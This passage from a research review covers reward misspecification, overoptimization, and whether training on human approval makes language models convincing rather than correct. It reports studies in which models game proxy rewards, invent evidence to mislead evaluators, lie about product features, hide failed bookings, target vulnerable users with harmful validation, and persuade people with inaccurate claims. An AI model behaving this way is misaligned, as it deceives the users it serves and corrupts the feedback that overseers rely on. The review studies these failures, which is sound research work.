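Capability mattered a great deal in a different kind of simulation. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to direct self-driving cars on a highway, set social-distancing rules during a COVID epidemic, give insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and fly a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these tasks. Some gave a goal too little weight, some replaced it with a different measure, and one measured only part of the road.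 They varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

Under five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly at some size. For example, in one traffic task the true goal was to keep commutes short, but the agent's reward was the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the far more numerous cars already on the highway never had to brake. This raised the average speed, but it made the average commute much longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

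Testing only the smaller networks would have given a developer little warning. The proxy and true rewards were usually positively correlated, even where agents exploited the proxy. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a small, trusted network. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

Some of the examples are less damning than others. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Its true reward fell because that reward also counted the political damage from restricting people before they could see many others falling ill. The larger diabetes networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall, even with an emergency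 visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. A well-insured patient might prefer that treatment. In Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and usually scored higher on the real game too.

These agents were small networks in simulators, so their results don't transfer directly to assistants, but they do suggest when capability should matter. Any chatbot can open with "Great question!", and a larger one has little advantage in doing so. Making a convincing case for a bad medical plan takes knowledge of medicine and of what the patient already believes, and a weak model may be unable to do it. This would create a capability threshold, which the two-cost model lacks. The nearly identical gaps at 1.2 and 6 billion parameters would then be weak evidence about models above that threshold.

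Language models show signs of such a change. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) observed in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* that larger models trained on a flawed coding test began to reason explicitly about the test and how to satisfy it.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) tabulates published trends with model size, which are inconclusive overall. Reward hacking and overoptimization get worse with size in some studies and better in others, while several groups report that larger models are more sycophantic. Most of the comparisons use two to five model sizes from a single family. Canale also ran a pilot on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, measuring how much training it took to bring sycophancy below a fixed level. The amount of training grew roughly as model size to the power 0.89, slightly more slowly than model size itself, but the estimate was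 too uncertain to rule out faster growth.

### What more feedback buys

If the trouble is an inaccurate proxy, collecting more comparisons should help. Gao and colleagues found that it did, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. They could not find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

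$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

The reasoning behind it is short. Suppose that the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ draws then beats the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers and says nothing about any others, so nobody can use it to do better, on average, than picking the best of those $2M$. The limit on KL divergence works similarly, because a budget of $K$ allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ answers. Whichever limit is lower caps the gain:

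$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of this cap.

Because of the logarithm, collecting more feedback increases the gain slowly. Ignoring $p$, doubling the gain means raising $M$ to the fourth power, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. The optimization budget $K$ should grow in proportion to $\log(pM)$, because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimization. In best-of-$n$ terms, ten times as many comparisons justify choosing from about ten times as many answers. Each further unit of KL divergence requires 2.7 times as much feedback. A developer who optimizes harder without collecting that feedback can expect the proxy score to keep rising after the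 gold reward has stopped rising.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted dependence on $M$ explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well. The pattern held when they added noise that changed a third of the preferences. All the answers came from one policy of 4 billion parameters, so the experiments did not test larger policies. They also left human preferences and actual policy training for later work.

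*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that overoptimization was more apparent when the proxy was trained on less data and more pronounced when the data were noisy. A larger reward model is a less dependable fix. Gao and colleagues found that $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the decline was gentler. But *HARVE* (2026) tested eight publicly available reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to fool the model. The largest did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of attack.

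It also matters when the feedback arrives. As training changes a policy, its answers become less like the ones that the reward model learned from. Developers can respond by collecting preferences on the new answers, training a new reward model and continuing from there. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues calculate that $k$ rounds covering a total distance $d$ give

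$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold reward with one reward model peaks at 1.8 when $d$ is about 4.5 and falls to 0.8 by $d = 10$. Covering the same distance in four rounds gives a gold reward of 6.3. The extra rounds offset only the part of the loss that $\beta$ describes, not the simple noise reflected in $\alpha$.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank each round, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimization remained. The best results came from pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting from the original policy each round. Policies that continued from an overoptimized version often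 failed to recover, even with a newer reward model.

New rounds help in these experiments because the gold model is fixed, but real users' standards may change. If Bob came to believe conspiracy theories, his new feedback would favour them.

### From a simulated judge to a user's life

The curves compare a proxy reward model with a gold model that stands in for a human judge, and the gold model can be wrong. On the riddle about holes and water, the answer with the highest proxy score among 30,000 described a pothole. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the correct answer, "A sponge".

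Mahmoud and colleagues measured a larger disagreement of this sort. They had three leading models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong grader with those from the original policy. The judges preferred the trained policy on 86% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers were 1.1 points more complete, 0.9 points less accurate and 2.9 points less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and very little to errors it should avoid. So training can make answers worse even when the grader applies its standard accurately.

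A deployed assistant's reward model predicts users' reports, which stand in for their real satisfaction. Gao and colleagues measured errors in the prediction. Their gold model's preferences are correct by definition, so it cannot represent a rater who picks an answer that only looks good. They acknowledge this as their main limitation. Real raters do make that mistake, and training an assistant on their approval can make it more common.

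A perfect reward model would therefore close the gap that these experiments measure but leave the gap between reported and real satisfaction unchanged. It would correctly predict five stars from the user whose career hasn't moved, and training would reward the assistant for earning them. More feedback wouldn't fix this either. If each rating is $q + m$ plus random noise, averaging many ratings removes the noise but not the influence $m$. When most users like hollow praise, a reward model trained on more ratings predicts their high ratings for it more accurately.

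## Whether training on human approval makes models convincing rather than correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports the best-known test of whether training on approval produces answers that only look right. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on stand-ins for human approval, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. The tasks had known right answers, so the researchers could compare approval with correctness.

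In the reading task, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), choosing one of two possible answers and arguing for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to test it. Evaluators earned more for accurate judgments and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

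For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. A task-specific one learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and a general one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

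| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved | Judgments that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Evaluators tried at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds versus 540) and writing slightly more tests.

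The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and defended one answer throughout, whereas the original sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions. In one example, evaluators caught the mistake in a program that passed 58% of the full tests but missed the mistake in a trained model's program that passed only 27%.

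Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, evaluators often chose "unsure" because nothing in the training had rewarded good explanations. So training could make these models more correct, but training on approval made them more convincing instead. This suggests that convincing people was easier than answering correctly only if correct answers would also have earned the reward, and in the reading task they mostly could not.

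### A reward model without the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) describe serious problems they found in the code when they set out to build on these experiments. The reward model for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training received only the first 480 or so tokens of the story. In a check they ran with GPT-4o, 86–88% of the examples with shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. In their rerun, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

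They then fixed the setup for the general reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with a newer Llama 3.1 model that could read longer texts, and had the model give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The training reward also rose, so the model was now earning it by answering correctly.

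The repair changed several things at once. When Chandna and colleagues removed the story and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline depended partly on the older model or the way it was prompted. They also found that the programming setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not rerun the programming training.

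According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators also work with limited information and cannot check a long article in a few minutes. The team added that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, even if the largest companies can avoid them. The defence works better for the reward model than for the model in training. Human evaluators are often hurried, but a developer gains nothing by training a model to answer questions about a story it never received.

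Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three settings and ran no human study, so it remains unknown how often the repaired model's wrong answers would fool people. Their critique also doesn't undo the original finding that human evaluators who had the passage in front of them approved many more wrong answers after training. It does change the explanation for that finding, since the model had little chance of earning its reward honestly. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

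### When improvement is blocked or invisible

Influence won in the original reading task because improvement was blocked for the model and invisible to its judge. In the two-cost model, a blocked improvement is simply one with a very high cost $c_q$. Invisibility needs a small addition. Suppose that only a fraction $v$ of the improvement shows up in the user's report, so that the report is $vq + m$. Training then favours

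$$q = \frac{wv}{c_q}, \qquad m = \frac{w}{c_m}$$

and influence's share of the report becomes

$$\frac{m}{vq+m} = \frac{c_q}{c_q + v^2 c_m}$$

With the starting costs used earlier ($c_q = 1$, $c_m = 4$), influence makes up 20% of the user's report when she can see all of the improvement. If she can see only half of it, influence's share rises to 50% and the improvement falls from 1 to 0.5. The gap happens to close in that case, because her report leaves out as much real help as influence adds. If she can see none of it, training doesn't favour any improvement, and her whole report is influence.

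Influencing users did not become easier in any of these cases. An assistant can therefore shift towards influence without becoming better at persuasion, if people start using it for work they cannot check. This could plausibly happen as assistants become more capable, since people bring harder problems to assistants that seem able to handle them.

Many everyday requests resemble the reading task. Someone who asks for a summary of a long report usually wants to avoid reading it, so they can't tell whether the summary is right. A patient who asks what a scan result means or a tenant who wants a lease checked has the same problem. A model has less room to improve its answer when a user asks which share will go up, or what an absent partner meant by a short message. The best answer may be that nobody can tell, which users are unlikely to rate highly. By contrast, a user can try a spreadsheet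 formula or a recipe the same day. Programming falls in between, because a program can pass a quick trial and fail a month later.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a shopping assistant that could see a full table of product features, while the customer had to ask about them. The researchers trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on ratings that a larger language model, playing the customer, gave at the end of each conversation. The ratings rose while the value of the purchases to the customer fell, eventually below zero. One trained model claimed that two of the three products on offer had the 8K resolution the customer needed, but none did.

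Liang and colleagues also tried showing the simulated customer how the purchase turned out before asking for a rating. Exaggerating then doesn't help the assistant, because the rating no longer depends on a prediction it can distort. With this change, ratings and value rose together. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two assistants and rate it on a five-point scale, before and after learning whether the product met their requirements.

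| Assistant trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Value of purchase | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

If we treat the later rating as real satisfaction, training on immediate ratings left a gap of about 1.1 points between reported and real satisfaction, while training on later ratings left none. This supports the worry that training on approval makes models convincing rather than correct more directly than the reading task does, because the assistant had the facts it needed to be honest. But its dishonesty raised immediate ratings by only 0.05 points, so a developer could have avoided it with almost no drop in ratings. The study was also artificial because participants shopped to assigned requirements, the assistant gave prewritten replies, and participants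 learned the outcome within the same session.

### A susceptible minority

Williams and colleagues, whose simulated booking assistant learned to hide a failed booking, also studied therapy-like conversations, advice about risky choices, and political discussion. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, then repeated the cycle with the retrained model. The model had already had safety training, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It encouraged users in damaging plans, played down the drawbacks of risky choices and agreed with extreme opinions. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

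In these runs, every simulated user could be won over by harmful means, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore changed the therapy simulation so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful validation. The model learned to recognize those users from background information and behaved badly only with them. In the main version, the background included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted without those hints.

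Such behaviour would hardly show up in an average rating. If 2% of users have a gap of three stars between reported and real satisfaction and the rest have none, the average gap is 0.06 stars. It also didn't show up in published tests of sycophancy and toxicity, where the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as before training.

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data, though it improved scores on some of the tests. Using another language model to discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but in the booking simulation the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them.

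These results depend on how the simulated users were written. Williams and colleagues call their risky-choice setup unrealistic and don't claim that their users are typical. They argue that even a small minority of real users who reward harmful answers would be enough to produce harmful behavior in the model. The experiments support the conclusion that training can lead a model to exploit this feedback if it exists and the model can tell who gives it, but they don't measure how common such feedback is.

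Simulated users are imperfect substitutes for real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulators gave more uniformly positive feedback, and more capable language models were not reliably better at imitating people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that tests with simulated users underestimated how often AI agents succeeded with Americans on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Training can improve simulators, however. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), specially trained simulators matched people's ratings of 909 tutoring and writing conversations more closely than simulators that had only been told how to behave.

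Not all of these errors exaggerate manipulation, since a simulated user who likes everything gives an assistant little reason to flatter. Williams and colleagues also cited a study of real people by Wen and colleagues as support, but critics including Carroll, who co-led the work on simulated users, have since weakened that support.

### Annotators and users

Paid annotators usually compare answers according to written guidelines, and the questions are seldom about their own lives, whereas users react to answers about their own plans and worries. Williams and colleagues expect user feedback to be easier to exploit, because a model normally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But users reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation. The difference is smaller in projects where annotators chat with the model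 themselves.

In Meta's experiment, training a model to earn more heart reactions from users conflicted with annotators' preferences. Han and colleagues took their helpfulness score from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, so the 16% fall in that score means that annotators would have liked the new answers less. It does not prove that users got less out of them. But there are reasons to trust the annotators' choices over the hearts. Users left hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, and the model trained to predict those hearts was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Putting less weight on hearts gave a better trade-off, with 9.7% more hearts and a 4% fall in helpfulness.

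The preference for validation also varies between groups of judges. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers from three large collections of human choices by how much each agreed with the user. The preferred answer was more often the one that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less, by 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers employed by Anthropic, 8.6 among Chatbot Arena users, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Much of the preference for agreement came in cases where the user was right.

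The groups differed more when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points among Chatbot Arena users, 3.4 among Anthropic's crowdworkers and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This is consistent with users rewarding undeserved validation more than annotators do. However, the three groups saw different conversations under different instructions, which could also explain the difference. The crowdworkers also had the largest margin overall.

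Giving an assistant information about the user can also make it more flattering, without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Assistants with a memory of past conversations routinely receive this kind of information.

Feedback from real users can expose errors in a reward model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot built on Llama 3.1 and optimized for engagement. For version 12, the reward model preferred the new answers to the old ones on 70.7% of prompts from users, well above the usual 50–65%. But in a live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that they had overfitted the reward model, and afterwards treated win rates above 65% as a warning. Exploiting a reward model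 is evidently easier than winning over the people it represents. The live test caught the problem, however, only because it measured engagement, which was what the developers wanted to improve. A live test of user ratings would not have revealed that a highly rated answer was false.

### How much approval training adds

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimizing a learned reward makes a model agree more with false beliefs. It does so when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the answers that score highest. In a simple case, the original model agrees with a user's false belief with probability $p$, and every agreeing answer scores $\delta$ more than every correction. After optimization of strength $\beta$, the probability of agreeing is

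$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta\delta}}{p\,e^{\beta\delta} + 1 - p}$$

If $\beta\delta = 1$, training raises a model's rate of agreement from 30% to 54%, but a model that started at 1% still agrees less than 3% of the time. If the reward favours corrections, $\delta$ is negative and agreement falls. The effect of training on human approval therefore depends on what raters prefer and how the model behaved beforehand.

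Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that most of the sycophancy is present before preference training. They gave three sycophancy tests to three families of open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at each stage of training. Models that had learned only from text and examples of good answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four.

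This is strong evidence that approval training is not the main cause of sycophancy, at least in small open models. It applies less to assistants trained on live reactions, because the models tested learned from fixed sets of preferences. The tests also measure how often a model agrees with or validates the user, not how convincing its mistakes are, and arguments rather than flattery misled the evaluators in the reading task.

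The formula also suggests that greater capability might help on some questions. When a model knows an answer well and seldom gives the wrong one, approval training has few wrong answers to amplify, which protects a user who has misremembered a date or a drug dose. A user who asks whether to confront her sister about an unpaid loan gets much less protection, because a model could plausibly argue either way and she has already hinted at the answer she wants.

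## How much capability adds to persuasion

Training an assistant on approval can make it more persuasive only by drawing out an ability it already has. A developer can make a model more capable by making it larger, improving its post-training (the training that follows its initial learning from text), or giving it more information about the user. Researchers have compared how these changes affect persuasion mostly by studying political opinions, because they can tell a model which side to argue and then measure how far people's views move. In these studies, persuasion is linked most strongly to post-training, less strongly to size, and only slightly to information about the user.

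### Size, post-training and personal information

The largest of these comparisons is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. It covers three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue one side, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation. It averaged 9.4 points across all conditions.

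Conversation made GPT-4.5 more persuasive. Reading a 200-word message by the model moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved them 3.6 points more than the message did.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computation used in its initial training. Each tenfold increase added about 1.6 points to persuasion (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1). The gain was 1.8 points among open models that the researchers had post-trained identically, which give the cleanest comparison, and 0.3 points (interval −1.2 to 1.9) among commercial models, whose post-training differs by company.

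The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o show why size predicted so little among commercial models. They are probably the same size, but the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. On the fitted line, a gain that large from size alone would take about 160 times as much computation. The later version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, which are probably much larger. Hackenburg and colleagues could not see what OpenAI had changed, so they cannot say which part of the post-training mattered.

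Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. Using 56,283 earlier conversations, they built a reward model that predicted how far each reply would shift the participant's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-$n$ sampling. This added 2.3 points of opinion change for open models but only 0.6 for commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' candidate replies were too alike to leave much choice. The opinion change produced by a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training the open models to imitate the most persuasive conversations added almost nothing.

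| Change | Effect before (points) | Gain (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computation | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Later post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 | 41% |
| Reward model for persuasion, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Reward model for persuasion, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

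The researchers tried several ways of using personal information. They put the participant's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt, trained models on conversations that came with details such as the participant's age and party, and gave the same details to the reward model. No method added more than one point. Tailoring helps only if different arguments work on different people, and on these issues people seem to have responded to much the same arguments.

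Part of the effect lasted. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

### More facts and more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight instructions, and the instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. Telling a model to recast the issue in moral terms worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the experimental conditions.

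About 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The later GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the earlier one's. Selecting replies with the persuasion reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. When the later GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

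Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. People would move by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start would move by 26.1. The assistant would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the experiments. A participant would therefore hear roughly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, instead of about 5 and 1.

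The errors may be a by-product of producing so many claims. One large Llama model was no more persuasive when told to use fabricated information than when given the ordinary instruction to use facts. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points, so this was a weak test.

Among the open models with identical post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Increasing a model's size therefore seems to improve both its helpfulness and its influence, at least if accuracy in a debate is a fair sign of helpfulness. By contrast, selecting replies for their effect on people seems to increase influence more than helpfulness. Training on users' reports of satisfaction also selects for an effect on people, although Hackenburg and colleagues did not test that reward.

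### Smaller studies of models and training

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies that compared models with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. It found practically no difference in persuasiveness on average (a standardized effect of 0.02, where 0.2 usually counts as small). Results varied widely between studies, but the type of model did not significantly explain the variation.

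This is weak evidence that the model doesn't matter. The studies of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 all used short written messages, and the studies of Claude all used conversations, so the data can hardly separate the effect of the model from that of the format. Hölbling and colleagues found that model, format and topic together accounted for 82% of the variation. A gain of one or two points per tenfold increase in computation would also be very hard to detect with 12 estimates.

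Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested the stages of post-training separately. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments. They had 835 Americans read either a neutral text or texts on ten political questions, written by GPT-4 or by the model at one of these stages. Training on persuasive arguments increased the average change in opinion by 73% over the conspiracy stage, a modest standardized effect (0.30). The final stage did not increase it significantly further. GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than the neutral text did, even though GPT-4 was told to persuade and given information about each reader.

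Dalmiere and colleagues, like Hackenburg and colleagues, found that a small model with suitable training can be more persuasive than a much larger one. Training by imitation worked for Dalmiere and colleagues but not for Hackenburg and colleagues. Dalmiere and colleagues drew the data for their final stage from the same collection of arguments as the stage before, so the model may have had little left to learn from it. They also needed the conspiracy stage to stop the model refusing to write persuasively. Persuasion training may likewise change a commercial model partly by making it more willing to persuade, rather than more skilled.

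Reinforcement learning can also train persuasion directly. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to change the stated opinions of another language model. It became about as persuasive as much larger models, and the skill carried over to other simulated listeners. But a reply that persuades a language model may not persuade a person, so the result is better evidence that persuasion can be trained than of how much people would change their minds.

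### Frontier models and developers' own tests

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. The models argued about a $15 minimum wage or lower college fees for illegal immigrants. In the August experiment, chatbots raised support for the lower fees by 20 percentage points, while a video made by human campaigners raised it by 13.5 points. An earlier experiment in a similar setting, with an older Claude model, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

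In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the most minds (19 points), followed by GPT-5 (16), Gemini 3 (15) and Grok 4 (12). Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their experiments don't test this directly, because neither compared old and new models on the same people. But Grok 4 took part in both, which allows a rough comparison. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok grew from 3.2 points with Sonnet 4 to 6.0 with Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's model went from 1.0 point behind Grok to 3.8 ahead. These changes suggest that models are becoming more persuasive, but they are small relative to the statistical error. The experiments also differed in design. In November the models argued both sides of each issue, always against the participant's own view, whereas in August they argued only one side.

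Instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. Telling GPT-5 to rely on information cut its effect from 20 points to 11, whereas the same instruction raised Claude's from 17 to 20. So the persuasive advantage of facts that Hackenburg and colleagues found does not hold for every model. Chen and colleagues also found that people moved less in conversations where the model hedged or acknowledged trade-offs. This is only a correlation, and a model might hedge more with people who are already resisting. But if hedging does reduce persuasion, training models to persuade would discourage them from expressing honest uncertainty.

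Some developers test their models for manipulation. Google DeepMind (2026) has an exploratory threshold for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in severely harmful ways. Gemini 3 Pro stayed below this threshold, according to the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The model was more effective than material that didn't involve generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities it assesses.

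The Gemini result counts against the claim that, as capability grows, influence becomes easier faster than improvement does. In the same tests, Gemini 3 Pro did better than earlier Gemini models on questions about laboratory biology and at machine-learning research, but showed no measurable increase in its ability to manipulate people. Chen and colleagues cite equally steep progress in other areas. Between June 2024 and December 2025, the accuracy of leading models rose from 54% to 93% on graduate-level science questions and from 1% to 41% on a set of research-level mathematics problems. A 15% gain in persuasion for ten times the computation looks slow by comparison.

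However, mathematics scores and shifts in opinion are measured in different units. An AI model can also get much better at mathematics without becoming more useful to someone who wants a promotion. In the two-cost model, the result depends on how much easier it has become to help with what the user asked for. The comparison is therefore more reassuring for programmers and scientists than for people seeking advice about careers or relationships.

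### From political opinions to satisfaction

People know far more about their own lives than about tuition policy, and this should make their satisfaction harder to change. Suppose that a user's current judgment is $x_0$ and the assistant argues for $x_1$. If she gives her own evidence a weight of $a$ and the assistant's case a weight of $b$, her new judgment is

$$\frac{a x_0 + b x_1}{a+b}$$

Suppose she starts at 40 out of 100 and the assistant argues for 80. On a policy she has hardly thought about, she might give her own evidence and the assistant's argument equal weight, which would move her to 60. On how her job is going, she might give her own evidence nine times as much weight as the assistant's argument, which would move her only to 44.

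There is a hint of this in the study by Dalmiere and colleagues, where opinions shifted by an average of 0.22 on statehood for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico, but by only 0.02 on whether social networks make people stupid. The researchers suggest that daily experience had already settled people's opinions on the topics where they moved least. But another of those topics was whether public officials should earn the minimum wage, which few people know from experience.

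*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* covers choices closer to personal matters. Some of its 10,101 participants divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the US, between a safe fund and a risky one, and others chose between two supplements for their sleep, digestion or inflammation. Some people discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In one version, it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. A comparison group read cards that favoured one option.

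In the financial task, both versions of the model reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, and more people staked part of a bonus on their choice. The model was weaker in the health task, where only the version instructed to manipulate reversed more preferences than the cards. The other version was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had. Neither version significantly raised people's willingness to give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

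This experiment can't establish whether people are harder to persuade about their own bodies. The supplements were made up, so participants had no experience of them. The cards for the health task, which contained fictional reviews from focus groups, may also have been unusually convincing. And choosing a fund or a supplement is different from judging how well one's life is going.

Private evidence also protects some judgments better than others. The user with the stalled career knows her pay and her mood, so an assistant would struggle to convince her that she has already been promoted. But when she rates the conversation, she is judging whether the plan will help, and she has almost no evidence about that yet. Her rating is therefore closer to an opinion on an unfamiliar policy, even though it concerns her own career. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment were in the same position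 until they learned how their purchases had turned out. But the dishonest assistant's initial rating was barely higher than the honest one's, so the experiment does not show that greater persuasive skill would have raised it much.

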